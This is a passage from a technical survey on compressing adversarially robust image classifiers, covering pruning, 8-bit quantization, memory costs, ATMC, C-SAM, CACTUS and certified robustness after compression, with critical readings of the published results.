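5. Run AutoAttack on the rounded network, with straight-through gradients, and compare the result with the one from before rounding.

Pruning comes before quantization because an 8-bit layer has only about 128 different magnitudes, so thousands of weights would tie and the pruning rule could not rank them. Fine-tuning also comes before quantization, because training a quantized network requires simulating the rounding, which is rarely worth the effort at 8 bits. The quantizer has to map zero exactly to zero, or the pruned weights become small nonzero numbers.

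### The memory count

Take a network with 14.7 million weights, slightly smaller than the VGG-16 in many of these experiments. Pruning to 90% sparsity divides the number of weights by 10, and going from 32 to 8 bits divides the size of each by 4, which suggests a saving of 40 times. But the device also has to know where the remaining weights belong. A mask with one bit per original weight takes 1.84 MB:

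| Version | Weights | Mask | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 32 bits | 58.8 MB | – | 58.8 MB | – |
| Dense, 8 bits | 14.7 MB | – | 14.7 MB | 4 times |
| 90% sparsity, 32 bits | 5.88 MB | 1.84 MB | 7.72 MB | 7.6 times |
| 90% sparsity, 8 bits | 1.47 MB | 1.84 MB | 3.31 MB | 18 times |
| 99% sparsity, 8 bits | 0.15 MB | 1.84 MB | 1.98 MB | 30 times |

At 99% sparsity, the mask is more than 12 times as large as the weights. It is then more compact to store the distance from each remaining weight to the next as an 8-bit number, with a filler entry for the few gaps longer than 255. If the remaining weights are scattered at random, they and their distances take about 0.32 MB, a compression ratio of roughly 185.

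Filter pruning needs no mask, so removing 90% of a network's weights this way and storing the rest at 8 bits makes it 40 times smaller than the 32-bit original. Its robust accuracy may be lower.

### Storing a pruned network in 8 bits

Sehwag and colleagues report that networks pruned with HYDRA lose less than half a percentage point of clean and robust accuracy when stored in 8 bits, even at 99% sparsity. They tested this on VGG-16 using adversarial examples transferred from the 32-bit network and the gradient-free Square Attack.

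| Network | Bits | Clean accuracy | Transferred examples | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 12 | 82.7% | 60.8% | 64.1% |
| Dense | 8 | 82.5% | 62.1% | 71.7% |
| Dense | 6 | 81.2% | 61.0% | 75.4% |
| 99% sparsity | 12 | 73.1% | 49.4% | 52.4% |
| 99% sparsity | 8 | 72.7% | 51.0% | 61.2% |
| 99% sparsity | 6 | 72.5% | 50.6% | 65.4% |

The claim holds for clean accuracy, but the evidence on robustness is weak. Accuracy under Square Attack rose by 9 points when precision fell from 12 to 8 bits. This is more likely a failure of the attack than a gain in robustness, because the attack keeps a random change only if it moves the model's outputs closer to an error, and rounding can hide small movements.

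The transfer attack also seems weak. The pruned network had 41.7% accuracy under PGD at full precision, and rounding to 12 bits should hardly change the network, yet the rounded version classified 49.4% of the transferred examples correctly. Sehwag and colleagues didn't run PGD on the rounded networks because the gradients of these networks are discontinuous, but they could have done so with straight-through gradients. A small loss at 8 bits is still plausible, since dense robust networks lose very little at that precision.

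### Pruning and rounding together

In the step-by-step pipeline, the pruning stage takes no account of the later rounding. Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, put both into one optimization problem. Their method, ATMC, minimizes the adversarial loss while limiting the form of every layer's weight matrix:

$$W = UV + C, \qquad \sum_{\text{layers}} \big(\|U\|_0 + \|V\|_0 + \|C\|_0\big) \le k$$

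The limit $k$ is the total number of nonzero entries in the network. The product $UV$ allows compression that a mask cannot achieve. For example, a 100-by-100 matrix filled with 0.5 has no zeros, but it is the product of a column of 100 ones and a row of 100 halves, which together have only 200 entries. The matrix $C$ corrects individual entries that don't fit such a pattern.

A second constraint handles quantization by limiting each of the three matrices to at most $2^b$ different nonzero values, where $b$ is the number of bits. ATMC learns these values, which need not be evenly spaced. The device stores a short code for each entry and looks up its value in a table. This saves memory, but a chip cannot multiply the codes directly as it can ordinary integers.

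Gui and colleagues solve the problem with ADMM, using one sparse copy of the weights and one quantized copy. Each update has four steps:

1. Attack a batch of images with PGD, using the sparse copy.
2. Update the sparse copy to reduce the adversarial loss and its distance from the quantized copy, then keep the $k$ largest entries.
3. Group the entries into clusters and replace each with its cluster's average, holding one cluster at zero.
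4. Update ADMM's record of how far the copies disagree.

If a matrix has the entries 0.05, 0.9, 1.1 and −0.5 and is limited to two distinct nonzero values, the third step changes the entries to 0, 1, 1 and −0.5.

They tested ATMC on a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10, with seven-step PGD at 8/255. Clean accuracy comes before the slash and PGD accuracy after it:

| Method | 0.5% of weights kept | 0.1% kept |
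|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, pruning, fine-tuning | 72.96 / 45.69 | 55.10 / 33.98 |
| Pruning during adversarial training | 75.63 / 48.13 | 55.64 / 35.32 |
| ATMC, 32 bits | 75.69 / 48.75 | 56.78 / 36.08 |
| ATMC, 8 bits | 74.86 / 48.10 | 55.88 / 35.29 |

With 0.5% of the weights kept, ATMC at 32 bits was 3.1 points more robust than the step-by-step method. Letting the mask change during training accounted for 2.4 points of that gain, and the matrix products added 0.6. The matrix products helped more under extreme compression, adding 3.2 points on a ResNet-101 that kept 0.08% of its weights, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

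A separate experiment compared ATMC's 8-bit training with rounding an ATMC network afterward. On SVHN, with 1% of the weights kept, the jointly quantized network had 69.54% PGD accuracy and the one rounded afterward had 68.55%. With 0.1% kept, they had 40.28% and 35.33%. Rounding may reduce accuracy more in a very sparse network because each neuron sums fewer weights, so their rounding errors cancel less. But the jointly quantized network used learned quantization levels and the other used evenly spaced ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of joint training.

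The published compression ratios are too high because Gui and colleagues count the bits for the nonzero values but not for their positions. The three matrices together have at least three times as many positions as $W$. If the number of nonzero weights is 0.5% of the original number of weights, fewer than one position in 600 is nonzero. If the nonzero positions are random, recording each one takes about 11 bits even with ideal coding, which is more than the weight itself takes. The 8-bit ResNet-34 is therefore about 340 times smaller than the original, not 800 times.

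At 90% sparsity and 8 bits, these results give little reason to replace the step-by-step pipeline, which also makes it easier to find which step caused a drop in performance. Joint training is worth trying when fewer than about 1% of the weights remain. The resulting network then needs testing with AutoAttack, because Gui and colleagues relied mainly on short PGD attacks.

### Compressing an ordinary network first

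Thorsteinsson and colleagues compressed ordinarily trained networks by pruning or 8-bit quantization, then briefly fine-tuned them with adversarial training. Their PGD attacks had 20 steps. If they used the same attack in training, each adversarial epoch took about 21 times as much computation as an ordinary one. Twenty ordinary epochs and three adversarial ones would then take about as much computation as 83 ordinary epochs, compared with 420 for their 20 epochs of full adversarial training.

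The pruning step removes the filters with the smallest sums of absolute weights. The main settings are 80% sparsity for pruning and 8 bits for quantization, chosen because they gave similar performance after adversarial fine-tuning on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. The pruned networks, like the quantized ones, reportedly came close to the robustness of full adversarial training.

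Their baseline was weak, though. Li and colleagues found that starting from an ordinary network produced a less robust full-precision network than starting from a robust one. Compressing an ordinary network therefore makes sense when no robust checkpoint exists and there is too little compute to train one.

Thorsteinsson and colleagues also tested vision transformers, while most experiments on compressing robust networks use convolutional networks. The same filter-removal rule can apply to a transformer if it removes the corresponding groups of weights instead of filters.

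### Compression-aware sharpness minimization

C-SAM, He and Chen's 2026 method that perturbs the pruning mask, has three stages. It first trains a dense network on ordinary images and altered versions of them. It then freezes the weights and learns the soft mask, with an extra penalty if the network's predictions under the soft mask differ from those under the final mask. Finally, it applies the final mask and fine-tunes the remaining weights.

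The network's final accuracy depends heavily on the starting mask. In the best setting, the largest 30% of the weights in each layer started with a mask value of 1. When only the largest weight started at 1, the network ended with 0.49% accuracy. Soft masks multiply the weights, so a mask with mostly small values probably shrinks the signal too much for training to recover.

He and Chen define certified accuracy as the share of images that have at least a 99.9% chance of keeping the right label when a natural change, such as a smile, is applied at random strength. They measured it on 100 images. This table gives clean accuracy / certified accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CelebA-HQ, a dataset of celebrity faces, and Flowers-102. The pruned versions have half their weights removed.

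| Network | CelebA-HQ | Flowers-102 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, ordinary training | 83.79 / 71 | 96.70 / 81 |
| Dense, adversarial training | 72.02 / 14 | 86.80 / 26 |
| Lowest magnitude | 81.98 / 66 | 87.90 / 55 |
| HYDRA | 51.19 / 48 | 77.87 / 64 |
| C-SAM | 79.09 / 74 | 96.33 / 91 |

With 100 images, the sampling error is about four points, so C-SAM's small lead over the dense network on faces could be noise. Its lead over magnitude pruning on flowers is much too large to be noise. The headline gain of 42 points comes from GoogLeNet, where C-SAM had 49% certified accuracy and magnitude pruning had 7%. But magnitude pruning had reduced that network's clean accuracy to 44%, which made it a weak baseline.

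Adversarial training did badly on this measure, which suggests that resistance to natural changes is largely separate from resistance to pixel attacks. The certificate also allows rare failures. An image still passes if one strength in 2,000 changes its label, and an attacker who controls the strength could choose that one.

### Training for a proof

Certified training aims for a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, tracks the range of values that each neuron can take while the attacker changes the pixels. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$, its outputs have

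$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $b$ is the layer's bias and $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Suppose a neuron has weights of 2 and −1, and its inputs are 0.5 and 0.2, each of which can vary by 0.1. The output has a midpoint of 0.8 and a half-width of 0.3, so it lies between 0.5 and 1.1. At the last layer, the image is certified if the lowest possible logit of the true class exceeds the highest possible logit of every other class.

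The ranges are often too wide because the method treats inputs as if they varied independently. If two neurons both carry the same value between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but the method allows anything from −1 to 1. Training therefore has to make the ranges narrow as well as the answers correct. With $\underline{z}_y$ for the lowest logit of the true class and $\overline{z}_i$ for the highest logit of class $i$, the loss is

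$$L_{\text{IBP}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{\,\overline{z}_i - \underline{z}_y}\Big)$$

Training on the ranges from the whole perturbation budget tends to lower clean accuracy. A newer method, SABR, uses the ranges from a small box around an adversarial example instead. The smaller box doesn't cover every attack, so a slower and more precise verifier has to certify the finished network.

Pruning can make certification easier. Deleting a weight from a layer never increases an entry of $|W|\,r$, so the layer's output ranges stay the same or shrink. *Can pruning improve certified robustness of neural networks?* (2022) focuses on unstable neurons, whose inputs may be either positive or negative. If a neuron's input lies between 1 and 3, ReLU leaves it unchanged and the verifier can treat the neuron as linear. If the input lies between −1 and 3, the verifier must cover both the positive and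 negative cases. The paper's method penalizes instability during training with NRSLoss, then removes the smallest weights.

### Certified accuracy after pruning

Sehwag and colleagues applied HYDRA to networks with certified training. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with clean accuracy before the slash and certified accuracy after it. CROWN-IBP and MixTrain are certified training methods. The small network has 0.21 million weights and the large one has 2.46 million.

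| Training and network | Dense | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP, large | 58.0 / 45.5 | 59.1 / 47.0 | 57.8 / 46.2 | 47.7 / 39.4 |
| CROWN-IBP, small | 53.3 / 42.0 | 53.5 / 42.9 | 49.5 / 40.0 | 34.6 / 29.5 |
| MixTrain, large | 63.8 / 47.7 | 65.7 / 49.6 | 60.2 / 45.3 | 42.7 / 35.3 |
| MixTrain, small | 62.5 / 46.8 | 54.8 / 41.0 | 50.7 / 38.3 | 27.0 / 24.9 |
| Smoothing, WRN-28-4 | 85.7 / 63.3 | 85.6 / 63.0 | 84.5 / 62.5 | 78.2 / 56.0 |

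Certified accuracy on the large network rose slightly at 90% sparsity. The extra training during fine-tuning is a simpler explanation for the rise than HYDRA's choice of weights or sparsity itself. Removing the smallest weights instead gave almost the same result with CROWN-IBP, 46.9%, so HYDRA's choice of weights doesn't clearly explain the rise. Neither does sparsity, since certified accuracy in another set of runs was 46.1% with either 10% or 90% of the weights removed.

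The large network at 90% sparsity kept about 246,000 weights, only slightly more than the dense small one, but its certified accuracy was 5 points higher with CROWN-IBP. Pruning a large network therefore seems to help here too. *VeriCompress* (2022) disputes that a large network is needed and reports that training compressed networks from scratch for certified robustness worked better than robust pruning.

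Randomized smoothing gave the highest certified accuracies, but it is poorly suited to small devices. Sehwag and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each image to compute a certificate, so a device certifying its own predictions would lose far more speed than pruning could gain.

### One network for several compressed versions

*Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) introduces CACTUS, a method for training a single network to stay certifiable after different amounts of compression. For each batch, CACTUS prunes a copy of the network to a random sparsity between 25% and 75%, averages the clean and certified losses of the full and pruned versions, and updates the shared weights. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255, training took 416 minutes, compared with 296 for SABR.

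These are the clean and certified accuracies of a seven-layer network at that budget:

| Version | SABR | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 52.38 / 35.13 | 51.97 / 34.76 |
| 50% sparsity | 51.65 / 34.52 | 52.18 / 34.74 |
| 70% sparsity | 49.96 / 31.73 | 51.94 / 32.46 |
| 70% sparsity, whole structures removed | 46.20 / 22.38 | 50.76 / 30.41 |
| 90% sparsity | 32.45 / 18.67 | 38.21 / 22.34 |

CACTUS helped most when pruning removed whole structures. Its 0.7-point lead at 70% sparsity with single weights removed is smaller than the spread between runs. (Another table in the paper makes this lead 3.6 points, but it seems to list SABR's results under the wrong sparsity levels.)

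CACTUS suits a device that must change its network's sparsity without retraining. If the final sparsity is known, pruning and fine-tuning look safer. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, CACTUS's certified accuracy fell from 61.90% to 35.23% at 90% sparsity, whereas HYDRA's fine-tuned large networks lost no certified accuracy.

For quantization, CACTUS looks for the most harmful change to the weights within a limit $\eta$ and trains the network to withstand it. Rounding with a step of $2\eta$ or less changes each weight by at most $\eta$, so the worst change raises the loss at least as much as rounding does. Xu and Singh can only approximate the worst change, so this isn't a guarantee, and it doesn't cover rounding the activations.

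In their tests, SABR's certified accuracy at 8/255 fell from 35.13% to 1.12% at 8 bits, while the version of CACTUS trained for quantization fell from 32.65% to 28.81%. The size of SABR's drop is suspicious. Even 16-bit floating-point numbers reduced its clean accuracy by 7 points, although such small rounding errors normally have almost no effect. The results for a ResNet-18 at 2/255 are probably a better indication of CACTUS's benefit. At 8 bits, SABR kept 41.23% certified accuracy and CACTUS kept 44.78%.

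Xu and Singh also trained one network for both pruning and quantization. It had 31.20% certified accuracy at 70% sparsity and 27.51% at 8 bits, each about 1.3 points below the network trained for only that kind of compression. They don't report a network that is both pruned and quantized, the version a device with little memory would use.

### Certifying the compressed network

A certificate applies to one function from images to labels, and compression changes that function. Suppose the true class's logit in the dense network exceeds every other logit by at least 0.3 everywhere within the budget, and pruning can change each logit by up to 0.2. The true class's logit may fall by 0.2 while another rises by 0.2, which reduces the margin by 0.4, so the old proof no longer rules out a mistake. Unchanged predictions on clean test images don't restore the guarantee, because the proof also has to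 cover all the altered images around them.

If a verifier treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, its proof doesn't cover the rounding in the quantized network that runs on the chip. Quantization-aware interval bound propagation, one of the methods that Xu and Singh compare with CACTUS, accounts for this rounding in both training and certification.

With randomized smoothing, some of the original work can carry over. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) reuses the guarantees of the original network to certify a modified one faster. If the original labels at least a share $p$ of noisy copies correctly, and the two networks disagree on at most a share $d$ of them, the modified network labels at least $p-d$ correctly. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, this guarantees the label against every perturbation shorter than

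$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p-d)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Sehwag and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.25$. At that noise level, a guarantee for changes of 2/255 to every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 picture requires about 96% of the votes. If the dense network has at least 98% and the compressed one disagrees on at most 1% of the noisy copies, the certificate survives. If the disagreement could be 3%, the guaranteed share falls to 95%, and that picture needs a new certificate computed from the compressed network's own votes.
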